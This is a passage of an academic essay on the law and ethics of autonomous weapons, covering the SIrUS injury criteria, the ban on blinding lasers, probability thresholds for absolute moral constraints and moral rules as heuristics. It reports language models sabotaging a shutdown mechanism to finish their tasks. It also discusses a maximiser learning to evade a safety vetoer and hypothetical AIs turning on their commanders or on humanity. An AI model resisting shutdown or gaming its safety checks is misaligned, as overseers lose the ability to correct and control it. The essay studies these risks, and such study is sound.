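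Public attitudes also have a place in the law. Diplomats at the Hague peace conference of 1899 adopted the *Martens clause*, which later treaties repeat. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice treated it as customary law in 1996. Human Rights Watch has appealed to it, and Sparrow suggests that it might supply the legal basis for a ban. But the clause doesn't specify how to measure public conscience, whose conscience counts, how large a majority is necessary or whether a passing mood would be enough, so it can't serve as a design specification.

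### Four medical criteria

In the late 1990s the ICRC tried to make a related rule measurable. The rule forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and it is one of the few laws of war that protect soldiers from each other. *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* traces it to a draft code from a conference at which 18 of the 32 members were military men. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 adopted the draft's basic provisions, which have since become customary law.

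The authoritative French text of the rule covers weapons that are *propres à causer* (apt to cause) unnecessary suffering. The 1907 English translation mistakenly used "calculated to cause", which made the designer's intention part of the test. Additional Protocol I corrected the wording to "of a nature to cause" in 1977. A weapon can therefore break the rule even if its makers meant no cruelty.

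However, nobody had said how much suffering was unnecessary, and governments had mostly banned weapons when the public found them abhorrent. After a symposium in Montreux in 1996, the ICRC brought together experts in medicine, law and weapons to set a clearer standard. They called their work the SIrUS project, after the rule's initials. The surgeon Robin Coupland edited their proposal and explained it in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998).

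The group worked from the wound to the weapon. Drawing on military publications and the ICRC's records of 26,636 wounded people, it established what ordinary bullets, shells and bombs do to those they hit. The ICRC's short film *The SIrUS project* (1998) presents these effects as a yardstick for injury that is *not* superfluous. The group proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design foreseeably has at least one of these results:

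1. It causes a specific disease, a specific abnormal state of body or mind, or a specific and permanent disability or disfigurement.
2. More than 25 per cent of the people it hits die in the field, or more than 5 per cent die in hospital.
3. It inflicts grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification.
4. Its effects have no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Coupland then applied the criteria to weapons that states had already banned or were thinking of restricting.

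| Weapon | Criteria that apply | Criteria that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 1 | 2, 4 |
| Exploding bullets | 2, 3 | none |
| Dum-dum bullets | 3 | 2 |
| Blinding lasers | 1, 4 | none |
| Buried anti-personnel mines | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| Burning weapons | 2 | 1 |

This is an impressive match for such a short list. The criteria also address a weakness in older bans, which define weapons by their technology. States outlawed dum-dum bullets in 1899 because of the huge wounds they made, but a faster legal bullet can make similar wounds. The third criterion would apply to the wound itself, whatever the bullet's speed or construction, and a laboratory could test for it.

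The numbers are not decisive. Among people who reached ICRC hospitals within a day, 4.6 per cent of those with bullet wounds died, compared with 6.2 per cent of those who had lost a limb to a mine. The 5 per cent threshold falls between the two, but there were only 55 deaths in the mine group, and sampling error alone could put either figure on the other side. The third criterion has no threshold. Bullets caused grade 3 wounds in 9.9 per cent of cases, so a rifle would fail if one such wound were enough. Coupland evidently meant a rate above about 10 per cent.

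The group also excluded the effects of buried mines from its definition of conventional effects. Mines were in wide use at the time, so they failed the test partly because of how the group had drawn the baseline. The criteria identify injuries that are unusual in war, which are not necessarily the worst ones. A chemical that made soldiers unconscious for an hour would arguably meet the first criterion, though most people would rather be unconscious than shot. Coupland acknowledges that this case is arguable, but doubts that anyone could control the dose on a battlefield and warns that an army might use the chemical to make people easier to kill. Nagel had expressed the same reservation about gas in Vietnam.

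The most serious difficulty is that the legal rule compares suffering with military advantage, while the criteria measure only suffering. Anti-tank weapons, for example, often kill the crew, so the second criterion appears to apply to them. Coupland replies that this criterion cannot settle whether they should be forbidden, because armies need weapons powerful enough to destroy tanks. This is reasonable, but it reintroduces the judgement about military need that the criteria were supposed to make unnecessary.

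The project won more support from doctors than from governments. By April 1999, 13 national medical associations and 16 other medical institutions had endorsed it. The ICRC presented it to government experts that May, and by the autumn was proposing that the criteria serve only as warning signs. States reviewing a weapon would establish whether its design caused any of the listed effects, weigh those effects against its military usefulness, and consider whether another lawful weapon could do the same job. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust, 2001) reports on a further meeting, which twenty states attended. The ICRC later stopped promoting the criteria. The change in 1999 suggests this was probably because governments would not accept a definition of unnecessary suffering that left out a weapon's military purpose.

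### The ban on blinding lasers

The ICRC learned in 1990 that several blinding lasers were under development. Wound data undermine their supporters' argument that it is better to blind an enemy soldier than to kill him. Of the people hit by ordinary weapons, at most 22 per cent died in the field, and about 5 per cent of those who reached hospital died there. At least 74 or so of every 100 soldiers hit would therefore survive, many with wounds that surgeons know how to treat. A laser that reliably destroyed the retina would leave all 100 permanently blind, and even the best eye hospitals had no effective treatment.

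In 1995 a conference in Vienna added a protocol to the 1980 UN convention on certain conventional weapons. It prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. States agreed on it without first settling what makes suffering unnecessary. Unusually, they acted before armies had used the weapons widely, although manufacturers had already produced some.

The protocol is a much better specification than the general rule because an inspector can ask whether a weapon contains a laser, how powerful it is and what the designers meant it to do. But Coupland points out that because the protocol names a device rather than an effect, it would not cover some other beam or chemical that blinded people just as permanently. The protocol also makes the designer's purpose part of the test, as the mistranslation of 1907 had done for the general rule. Lasers that measure distance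 or disable cameras remain legal, even though they may sometimes injure an eye.

### What software can do with such rules

When builders choose what an autonomous weapon will carry, they settle whether poison gas is degrading, so the program that selects targets doesn't have to. The simplest way to obey a ban on a device is not to install it. Leaving out a blinding laser is also far more dependable than installing one and programming the weapon not to use it.

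Software matters more for a rule about effects, because autonomy blurs a distinction on which the SIrUS project relied. Coupland separates injuries that result from a weapon's design from those that result from its use. The energy of a rifle bullet depends on design, but if a sniper aims at people's heads, the higher death rate results from use. In an autonomous weapon, the software that picks the point of aim is part of the design. A drone with an ordinary rifle and a program that always aimed at the head might kill well over 25 per cent of the people it hit. It would then meet the second criterion, although the same rifle in a soldier's hands would not.

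The same point applies to the exception for anti-tank weapons, which is based on the assumption that people will fire them at tanks. If engineers put an anti-tank warhead on a drone whose target profile includes individual soldiers, the reason for the exception no longer applies to many of the drone's attacks, even though the warhead is unchanged.

A program that only minimised deaths would make matters worse, because it would always choose a blinding laser over a rifle that was equally good at stopping a soldier. A trained system might also learn to blind people without being designed to. A ground robot that has a laser for measuring distance, and is rewarded in training for stopping attackers without killing them, might learn to shine the laser in their eyes. The soldiers would be just as blind as if the laser had been built for that purpose, but it is debatable whether the protocol would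 apply, because no engineer would have designed a blinding weapon.

Engineers could prevent much of this with fairly simple rules, such as never directing a laser at a face, never aiming at the head, and never using a particular warhead against a person outside a vehicle. These rules are close to proper specifications, because the machine only has to recognise faces, heads and vehicles rather than assess suffering, and testers can agree on the right answers. But somebody must first judge which combinations of weapon and target are cruel. Such rules cannot meet Sparrow's objection, because it applies to every autonomous attack on a person.

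That advance judgement belongs in the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, starting from their study and development. A review can take military need into account and apply a rule that has no numerical threshold, unlike the SIrUS criteria in their first form. Reviewers can also consider whether a less cruel weapon would be enough, as the ICRC proposed in 1999. A program limited to the weapons on board cannot make that comparison.

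Weapons reviews are useful only if states carry them out. Daoust reported in 2001 that few countries were known to have a review procedure, among them Australia, Germany, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The ICRC had also been pressing governments to be more open about how they conducted reviews and what they concluded. A reviewer who examined only an autonomous weapon's warhead and laser would miss the drone that shoots people in the head and the robot that had learned to blind people. The review would have to test the complete system and record where on the body it aims and which munition it picks for which target.

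## Absolute rules when the facts are only probable

A drone has to recognise people and vehicles to follow a rule such as "never use this warhead against a person outside a vehicle", and no recognition system does so with certainty. The system returns a probability, such as a 96 per cent chance that the figure ahead is a combatant. The constraint against attacking civilians doesn't specify how high that probability must be before the weapon fires, so someone has to decide.

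### Zero risk, certainty or a threshold

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes three ways to apply an absolute prohibition to an act that might break it. If the rule forbids every act with any chance of breaking it, the weapon can never fire, because no sensor is free of error. If the rule forbids only acts that are certain to break it, the weapon may fire at almost anyone, because no target is ever certain to be a civilian. The third option, which Arkin's governor used, is to allow a shot only if confidence that it complies with the rule is above a threshold.

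Whoever sets the threshold seems to decide how much benefit would outweigh the harm of attacking a civilian. A program that simply weighs benefits against harms would fire whenever *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the probability that the target is lawful, *B* is the benefit of striking a lawful target, and *C* is the harm of striking a civilian. This is the same as firing whenever *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). The threshold would therefore be 95 per cent if a wrongful strike were 19 times as bad as a lawful one is good, and 99 per cent if it were 99 times as bad. An engineer who lowers the threshold from 99 to 95 per cent accepts more civilian deaths in order to stop more enemy fighters, which is the kind of trade-off a constraint was supposed to rule out.

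A fixed threshold differs from weighing in one way. The weighing program would accept less certainty when more was at stake, whereas a 95 per cent threshold forbids a shot at 94 per cent confidence, however many lives it might save. But it is hard to explain why such a small difference in confidence should matter so much, or why the threshold should be 95 per cent rather than 93.

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, gives a reason for a particular probability threshold. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of merit and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney's example is a promise that someone may or may not have made, but the reasoning also applies to a target who may or may not be a civilian. Suppose an absolutist ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as sparing a civilian, hitting a combatant, sparing a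 combatant and hitting a civilian. Let *q* be the probability that the target is a civilian.

| | Chance of the best outcome | Chance of at least the second best | Chance of at least the third best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | *q* | *q* | 1 |
| Fire | 0 | 1 − *q* | 1 − *q* |

When *q* is at least 0.5, holding fire dominates, so firing is irrational as well as wrong. The threshold is principled, but hardly anyone would accept a weapon that fired whenever its target was slightly more likely than not to be a combatant. Tarsney treats the figure as a minimum and leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds, which engineers would still have to find.

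### Two hundred strikes

Even a strict threshold leads to wrongful attacks if an army uses the weapon often enough. Suppose each strike has a 1 per cent chance of error and the errors are independent. The probability that 200 strikes are all correct is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, which leaves an 87 per cent chance of at least one wrongful attack. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent would require a confidence of 0.99^(1/200), or about 99.995 per cent, in each strike, which is roughly one error in 20,000 strikes.

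It would be very hard to show that a weapon was this reliable. Testers would need about 60,000 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below one in 20,000. The recogniser's reported confidence may also be wrong. In fog, a network that reports 96 per cent confidence might be right only 90 per cent of the time.

Software errors are often not independent, because every copy has the same weaknesses. If one drone mistakes a type of farm tool for a rifle, they all will. In the extreme case, the 200 strikes are either all correct or all wrong, with a 1 per cent chance that all are wrong. The expected number of wrongful attacks is two whether errors are independent or all occur together, so a limit on the chance of at least one error is a poor specification on its own.

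### Two targets at 96 per cent

Thresholds also produce verdicts that seem to conflict. Suppose a weapon may attack only with at least 95 per cent confidence that it will not hit a civilian, and it has identified two men as combatants with 96 per cent confidence each. It may attack either man alone. But if the errors are independent, the probability that both are combatants is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.2 per cent, so it may not attack the pair. With 17 such targets, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one is a civilian.

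Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises this problem with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting. In the example, morality permits killing someone who is causing the avalanche deliberately but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing it by accident, and the marksman can't be sure whether either skier is acting deliberately. If the chance that each is innocent falls just below the limit for shooting, the marksman may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but apparently may not shoot both.

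Huemer thinks this violates a principle called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and to do B whether or not one does A, then it is acceptable to do both. The "whether or not" excludes cases where the acts interfere with each other, such as when cutting either of two wires would disarm a bomb but cutting both would set it off. The two shots don't interfere in this way.

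### Counting by the shot, the shooter or the victim

Tarsney replies that each choice should be judged separately. An absolutist will not tell one lie even to avoid telling five lies later, so they have no reason to add up possible wrongs across choices. If each shot is permissible on its own, the marksman may fire both.

Jackson and Smith also imagine that the marksman could kill both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney says this would still be two choices, because the marksman could have spared either skier. But if the only options are to kill both or neither, there is just one choice, and the threshold forbids it. By this reasoning, a drone with two small missiles would be allowed to attack both men in the 96 per cent example, while a drone with one large bomb would not, even if the risk to civilians were identical. Tarsney accepts that such results are extremely counterintuitive, but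 argues that absolutists have no better way to avoid the problem.

Another approach gives each agent a limited budget of risk. Huemer objects that a jury might need 99 per cent certainty to convict if it had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence, while a new jury would need only 95 per cent. Similarly, a drone that had nearly used up its budget would have to spare a man whom a new drone could attack on the same evidence. A single budget for the whole army would treat the drones alike, but the standard of proof would rise with every strike until nobody could fire.

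*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends the threshold by basing the constraint on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each of the two men has a 4 per cent chance of being a civilian whom the weapon wrongly attacks, and attacking the other man doesn't change that chance. Firing both shots is therefore permissible if each shot is permissible on its own.

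Huemer shows that a rule limiting only the risk to each individual has terrible implications, even though it solves this problem. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and a soldier has two ways to end a just war. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian. Or he could have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. The rule forbids shooting the brother but allows the missile strike, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent. A defender could add a limit on total harm, but that would again forbid some combinations of individually permissible shots.

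Huemer argues that the doctrine of double effect doesn't avoid this problem. A pilot can be sure of his own intentions even when he is unsure whom his bomb will hit, but the uncertainty comes back when someone deliberately kills a person who might be innocent. If the rule forbade only specifically intending to harm *an innocent person*, the terror bomber wouldn't break it either, since his plan would work just as well if everyone in the city turned out to be a combatant.

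Huemer proposes giving up absolute constraints. If a certain wrong counts against an act with some finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of that wrong counts with weight *pW*. Two risky shots then count twice as much as one, and no paradox arises. But a great enough benefit can then outweigh any constraint, as with the penalty of ten extra deaths in the Transplant example.

### One threshold for a whole fleet

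Tarsney's defence is harder to apply to software than to soldiers. Soldiers decide case by case whether to fire. An engineer who writes a 95 per cent threshold into the software of 10,000 drones makes a single decision that governs every strike.

One of Tarsney's own examples comes close to this. Suppose it is permissible to take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, with different potential victims, and it seems that one person may do so a thousand times, or press a thousand buttons at once. Adding a master button that does the same as all the others also seems harmless. If the separate buttons are then removed, only the master button is left, and pressing it has a 99.996 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should resist this last step, which turns a thousand choices into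 one.

The engineer who sets the threshold can only decide on all the strikes at once, as with the master button. A commander who launches drones one at a time and can recall them still decides on each strike separately, so Tarsney's defence is available to the commander of a supervised weapon but apparently not to its designer. The designer can get closer to the commander's position by letting the commander set the threshold, or by requiring a fresh decision for each area and period.

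Constraints may apply differently to policies than to individual acts. Huemer points out that any criminal justice system that convicts on less than absolute certainty will punish some innocent people, yet few people want to abolish the courts. He takes this as evidence against absolutism. An absolutist could answer that setting up a court whose mistakes are foreseeable is different from knowingly convicting an innocent defendant. The same distinction would help the engineer, but then the absolute rule governs individual acts, and some other standard must determine how many mistakes a system may make.

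A constraint also becomes harder to satisfy as the system plans further ahead. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which analyses moral theories as problems of computation, treats rules as a filter that admits a plan only if it satisfies them at every moment up to the planning horizon. A longer horizon adds conditions, as including more people usually does, so fewer plans qualify and sometimes none do. If a drone must be 99 per cent sure that its plan will harm no civilian, it might find many acceptable plans for the next minute but none for a six-hour patrol.

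### How much risk civilians could accept

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, try to say how many mistakes are tolerable without simply adding up lives. They compare weapons to bridges. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and if a once-in-300-years rain destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that morality requires the *tolerance level*. They suggest that it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Each of those non-combatants would have had a right not to be attacked, but nobody would be to blame for the deaths if the weapon met the tolerance level.

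The acceptable level depends on how the risk is distributed. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. They compare four policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
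| G | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F causes fewer deaths than E but exposes a million people to five times their original risk for the benefit of others. G is unequal but makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble G, because the army's own soldiers would leave the battlefield and the enemy's civilians would be safer. H might be fairer, but no weapon could spread the risk equally between absent soldiers and civilians who live in the war zone. They therefore propose that the weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk must be as low as technology allows.

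This is a good answer to the objection that such weapons shift risk from soldiers to civilians, but both comparisons are easy to get wrong. An army with cheap drones may attack more often. If soldiers made 100 strikes with a 2 per cent error rate and drones made 300 with a 1 per cent rate, the drones would make three wrongful attacks and the soldiers two. The average can also hide a policy like F. A recogniser that rarely made mistakes except with farmers carrying tools could reduce the risk to civilians overall while increasing it for farmers. Simpson and Müller's argument requires a justification that each person could accept, so a test of the weapon would have to report errors by group.

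Sparrow doubts that it is enough for autonomous weapons to outperform soldiers. He argues that Arkin's standard, under which a weapon is acceptable if it discriminates better than people typically do, rests on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view of ethics. He thinks the same of a version that appeals to consent. Simpson and Müller insist that their argument is not consequentialist, but it depends on what civilians could reasonably agree to before they know whom the weapon will kill.

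Suppose intelligence reliably shows that 99 of the 100 men in a camp are fighters. A weapon that shot all 100 would have an error rate of only 1 per cent, although it had not examined any of them. Most people would say that it had failed to distinguish the civilian from the fighters. Simpson and Müller can agree if a closer look was feasible, because their second condition would have required it. They disagree with Sparrow's side only about what to do when some chance of error remains after the weapon has done everything feasible, a chance that no soldier can eliminate either.

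### A formal model of absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a decision rule that keeps constraints absolute while allowing small risks. Each act has an *expected deontic weight*, which measures how far it can be expected to uphold or violate the agent's duties, and an *expected value*, which measures how good its results are likely to be. The agent rounds the deontic weight to the nearest multiple of a number *n* that depends on the context, then chooses the act with the best rounded weight, using expected value only to break ties.

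Suppose each wrongful killing has a weight of −1 and *n* is 0.1. The rule then works as follows:

| Attack | Expected weight | Rounded weight | Permissible if the weapon could hold fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One man, 96 per cent likely to be a combatant | −0.04 | 0 | yes, if valuable enough |
| Two such men in one attack | −0.08 | −0.1 | no |
| A truck with a 1 per cent chance of holding 20 civilians | −0.2 | −0.2 | no |

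A weapon that needed only 95 per cent confidence that no civilians were inside the truck could attack it, because the probability is 99 per cent. Barrington's rule improves on this plain threshold by also taking into account how many would die. This is one reason Barrington rejects the *discounting* approach, which *Ignoring the Improbable* (Barrington, 2022) describes as a way of making absolutist theories usable by ignoring sufficiently small chances.

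The rule also allows a choice between bad options. Suppose a drone's engine fails and it must come down on one of two streets, with expected weights of −0.41 and −0.42. Both round to −0.4, so the drone may choose by expected value, whereas a plain threshold would forbid both streets. Engineers face the same problem with safety "shields", programs that block a learning system's actions if they are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. *Towards Responsible AI* explains that a shield with an absolute threshold may leave no permitted action, in which case the system should take the safest action available. A relative threshold compares each action with the safest. If the safest is 75 per cent likely to avoid harm and the threshold is 0.6, the shield allows any action that is at least 45 per cent likely to avoid it (0.6 times 75).

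However, the model does not solve the problem of the two skiers. It forbids killing two men in one attack but allows killing them in two separate attacks. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer once an agent has taken some risk, which in effect gives it a risk budget. The value of *n* still needs a justification.

Barrington proves that an agent following this rule cannot be described as maximising expected value, because it violates the Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, if you ought to do something when a fact is true and also when it is false, you ought to do it when you don't know. In the example used in the proof, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber. Exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded, and pulling the trigger would save many other people only if it also killed her:

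| | The chamber that will fire is loaded (1%) | It is empty (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | many others die | nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, the duty not to kill would forbid pulling the trigger. If he knew it was empty, pulling would frighten Amber for nothing. But when he doesn't know, the 1 per cent risk is treated as zero, and the chance of saving many people makes pulling the right choice. Barrington considers this reasonable for an absolutist, since only under uncertainty does pulling the trigger offer a chance of the benefit without the duty applying.

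If Ronnie could look inside the revolver first, he would not pull the trigger, whatever he saw, so his own rule favors not looking. Worryingly, the same rule in a weapon could sometimes favor firing before taking a second look at the target. Engineers could require the second look separately, but the decision rule would not always favor it.

### Whether absolute constraints make a system safer

Barrington's best argument for building in constraints concerns mistakes, and it does not assume that absolutism is the correct moral theory. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, either its makers would want this or something has gone wrong with the AI. Suppose the prior probability is one in a million that its makers would want this and one in a hundred that the AI has gone wrong in this way. The conclusion is then about 10,000 times more likely to be a mistake than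 to be right, so a rule that blocks it will almost always help. The same holds for a weapon whose calculations favour bombing a school. It holds much less clearly when the target is a man who may be carrying a rifle, because lawful attacks on such men are common.

Barrington claims three more benefits. A constraint could stop an AI from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, even if the AI correctly judged that outcome to be better. It could stop a system that learns by trial and error from trying catastrophic actions even once. It could also make an AI accept correction, because even an AI that preferred to keep running might recognise a duty not to interfere with its off switch.

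To train such a system, Barrington suggests punishing it for taking excessive risks even when they turn out well. A medical AI would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovers. Another method uses two modules, a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks unacceptable risks, much like Arkin's controller and governor. Barrington argues that the maximiser will learn not to propose what the vetoer will block, so the environment will not push the system back towards simply maximising value. But the maximiser could equally learn which bad proposals the vetoer fails to recognise. For example, a drone might learn to approach civilians from an angle that makes them look more like combatants.

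D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that moral rules are a dependable way to make AI safe. One problem is that nobody has found a generally accepted way to combine absolute prohibitions with decisions under risk. D'Alessandro notes that a simple threshold gives no reason to prefer causing a thousand deaths to causing human extinction if it forbids both. Barrington's rounding does give a reason, but its threshold is still arbitrary.

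D'Alessandro also argues that standard deontological theories can recommend disastrous actions. Many of these theories hold that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. Creating a person causes that person some suffering, so a powerful AI that took this principle literally might conclude that having children is wrong. If it expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings and wanted to minimise its own future wrongs, it might try to disable humanity first. Other versions of deontology hold that a million deaths are no worse than one.

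These arguments concern AI systems far more powerful than a drone, and mostly address whole moral theories rather than a few fixed prohibitions. A rule against killing civilians would forbid the attack on humanity if it applied to each act. But if engineers wrote the rule as "minimise the number of civilians you will ever kill", a sufficiently capable weapon that predicted its commander would misuse it might have a reason to attack the commander.

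Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply the same structure to the off switch in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They argue that an instruction to shut down must have *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. With ordinary finite values, a machine could rationally evade shutdown if its task were valuable enough. An absolute rule about shutdown largely avoids the difficulty about thresholds, because a machine can usually recognize an authenticated stop command with far more certainty than it can tell whether a man in a field is a civilian.

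A machine may still not follow the priority its makers write down. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. When the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's requests, most models became more likely to resist.

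## Moral constraints as heuristics

Even if engineers give a rule top priority in a machine's instructions, the machine may not follow it. If they make the rule exact enough to test, it may no longer cover some of the people it was meant to protect. Both problems are reasons to consider having people, rather than the machine, apply the moral constraints. The people who design, review and launch an autonomous weapon would use rules such as "never use civilians as a means" to guide their own judgement. They would give the machine only narrower rules derived from these, such as a list of permitted targets or, in minimally-just AI, a ban on striking anything marked with a red cross.

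Treating moral constraints as heuristics is attractive because a heuristic can do some good before anyone has defined its terms. A planner who asks whether an attack uses civilians will notice the fault in plan B, which kills two farmers to draw a rocket crew away from its launcher, without first solving the closeness problem. But the proposal is only about where to put the constraints, so people who accept it can still disagree about what a constraint is, and will then give different advice when following one has serious drawbacks.

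### Rules of thumb for good outcomes

One view is that moral constraints are only rules of thumb for producing good outcomes. The British philosopher Richard Hare developed this view in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished critical thinking, in which a person works out what would be best for everyone affected, from intuitive thinking, in which the person follows simple principles learned beforehand. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" with extreme human weaknesses, who could manage only intuitive thinking. Real people fall in between. Hare thought they should use calm moments to choose the principles that do the most good when people hold them firmly, and then stick to them under pressure. He had already defended the rules of war in a similar way in 1972, in a reply to Nagel's "War and Massacre".

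On this view, the rule against using civilians depends on the prediction that it will prevent more bad attacks than good ones. An officer considering plan B is probably wrong about something, such as whether the crew will leave their posts or whether there is a gentler way to stop them. Dignity matters because soldiers who despise the enemy are more likely to shoot prisoners, and the ban on poison gas matters because the other side may respond with gas of its own. If a blinding laser reduced deaths and suffering without such side effects, there would be no case for banning it.

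The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Moral Heuristics* (2005), argued that many everyday moral rules are useful shortcuts that lead to mistakes in unusual conditions. In an experiment he discusses, people chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first, although it nearly doubled the risk, apparently because being killed by a safety device feels like a betrayal. Someone who agreed with Sunstein might explain the revulsion at killer robots as a good rule about machines applied where following it leads to more deaths. Sparrow would answer that this begs the question, because the objection does not depend on the number of deaths.

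On Hare's theory, people need firm constraints because they are hurried, ignorant and biased in their own favour. A weapon without these weaknesses would be closer to the archangel and ought simply to minimise harm, so a good enough machine would not need the constraints its commander does. No current system seems close to that. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded on bad grounds that the person it was attacking was simulated, which is the kind of convenient reasoning that makes firm principles useful. Whether a weapon needs a built-in constraint would then depend on the mistakes it tends to make, and the answer could change with every new model.

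### Duties that people apply through rules of thumb

Someone can also hold that a constraint is a real duty and that only the method of applying it is a rule of thumb. In the law of war, for example, soldiers have a duty not to attack civilians, and Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The presumption will sometimes protect a fighter, which is acceptable because its purpose is to help soldiers keep the duty.

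MacIntosh describes professional codes, the laws of war and military rules of engagement in much the same terms. These rules do not cover all of people's moral duties, but following them will usually lead to defensible actions.

MacIntosh's conclusion is the opposite of the proposal's. If so much moral training consists of rules of thumb, programmers can build much of it into a machine. The rules can be programmed, but, as MacIntosh grants, a machine with nothing else would not know when to break them. A medic trained to treat the worst wounded first will abandon that order if a building is about to collapse on the others. The duty view's main reason for keeping people involved is that they know what the rules are for.

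Planners could apply the constraints by asking fairly plain questions. To check whether a plan uses civilians, they can ask if it would still work with the civilians somewhere else. The passers-by whose headlights lit up the launcher would confuse a program, but a person can see at once that only the light is useful. For dignity, the planner can ask Nagel's question, whether the attacker could justify the attack to the victim. For degrading weapons, a reviewer can be suspicious of any injury that keeps getting worse after the soldier is out of the fight. These questions help planners detect wrongs but don't define them, so a planner may reject the answer in a particular case without giving up the duty.

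### Prompts to stop and look again

The least ambitious form of the proposal treats constraints as prompts, which tell people when to examine a decision more closely but give no verdict. The SIrUS criteria ended up in this role when the ICRC offered them as warning signs for legal reviewers. A reviewer of an autonomous weapon could have similar prompts:

- In simulation, the weapon achieves less when the testers remove the civilians.
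- The target profile includes human beings.
- The weapon tends to hit one part of the body.

Each of these triggers is close to a specification, because testers can check whether it applies. The judgement that follows need not be specified. The first prompt would flag both plan B and the harmless case of the headlights, which the reviewer would then have to tell apart. This division seems to suit the constraints, since they are much more useful for identifying suspicious cases than for settling them.

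A prompt's effect depends on how people respond to it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved all of them. The requirement may have had some effect, because officers who expected a refusal would not have asked, but a review that never ends in a refusal is weak protection.

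Medicine offers better measurements. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) followed eight hospitals that made surgical teams pause to confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. When hospitals across Ontario adopted such checklists, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found a fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. The results may differ because teams that chose the checklist used it to think, while many in Ontario only ticked the boxes. An army may also be less motivated to protect the enemy's civilians than surgeons are to keep their patients alive.

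### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when someone decides what is forbidden. Lawmakers decide this in advance when they write a rule, while a standard leaves the decision to whoever applies it to a particular case. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth the effort for situations that recur often in much the same form. They also fail more predictably, since 55 is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road at noon.

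A design specification is a rule in this sense, and most of the moral constraints are standards. Kaplow's reasoning suggests writing rules for situations a weapon will encounter thousands of times, such as an emitter that matches the signal library, and leaving rare and varied ones to judgement. But while a driver can apply a standard on the road, an autonomous weapon has no operator to apply one during an attack. People have to apply it before launch, using forecasts, or after the attack, when it is too late to protect the victim.

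A learned judge, like the one that could replace the governor's handwritten conditions, is still likely to turn an open standard into a hidden rule. It can return an answer to the question "is this harm excessive?" at the moment of attack, but its training examples will already have fixed a rule that no one wrote down.

### From dignity to a design requirement

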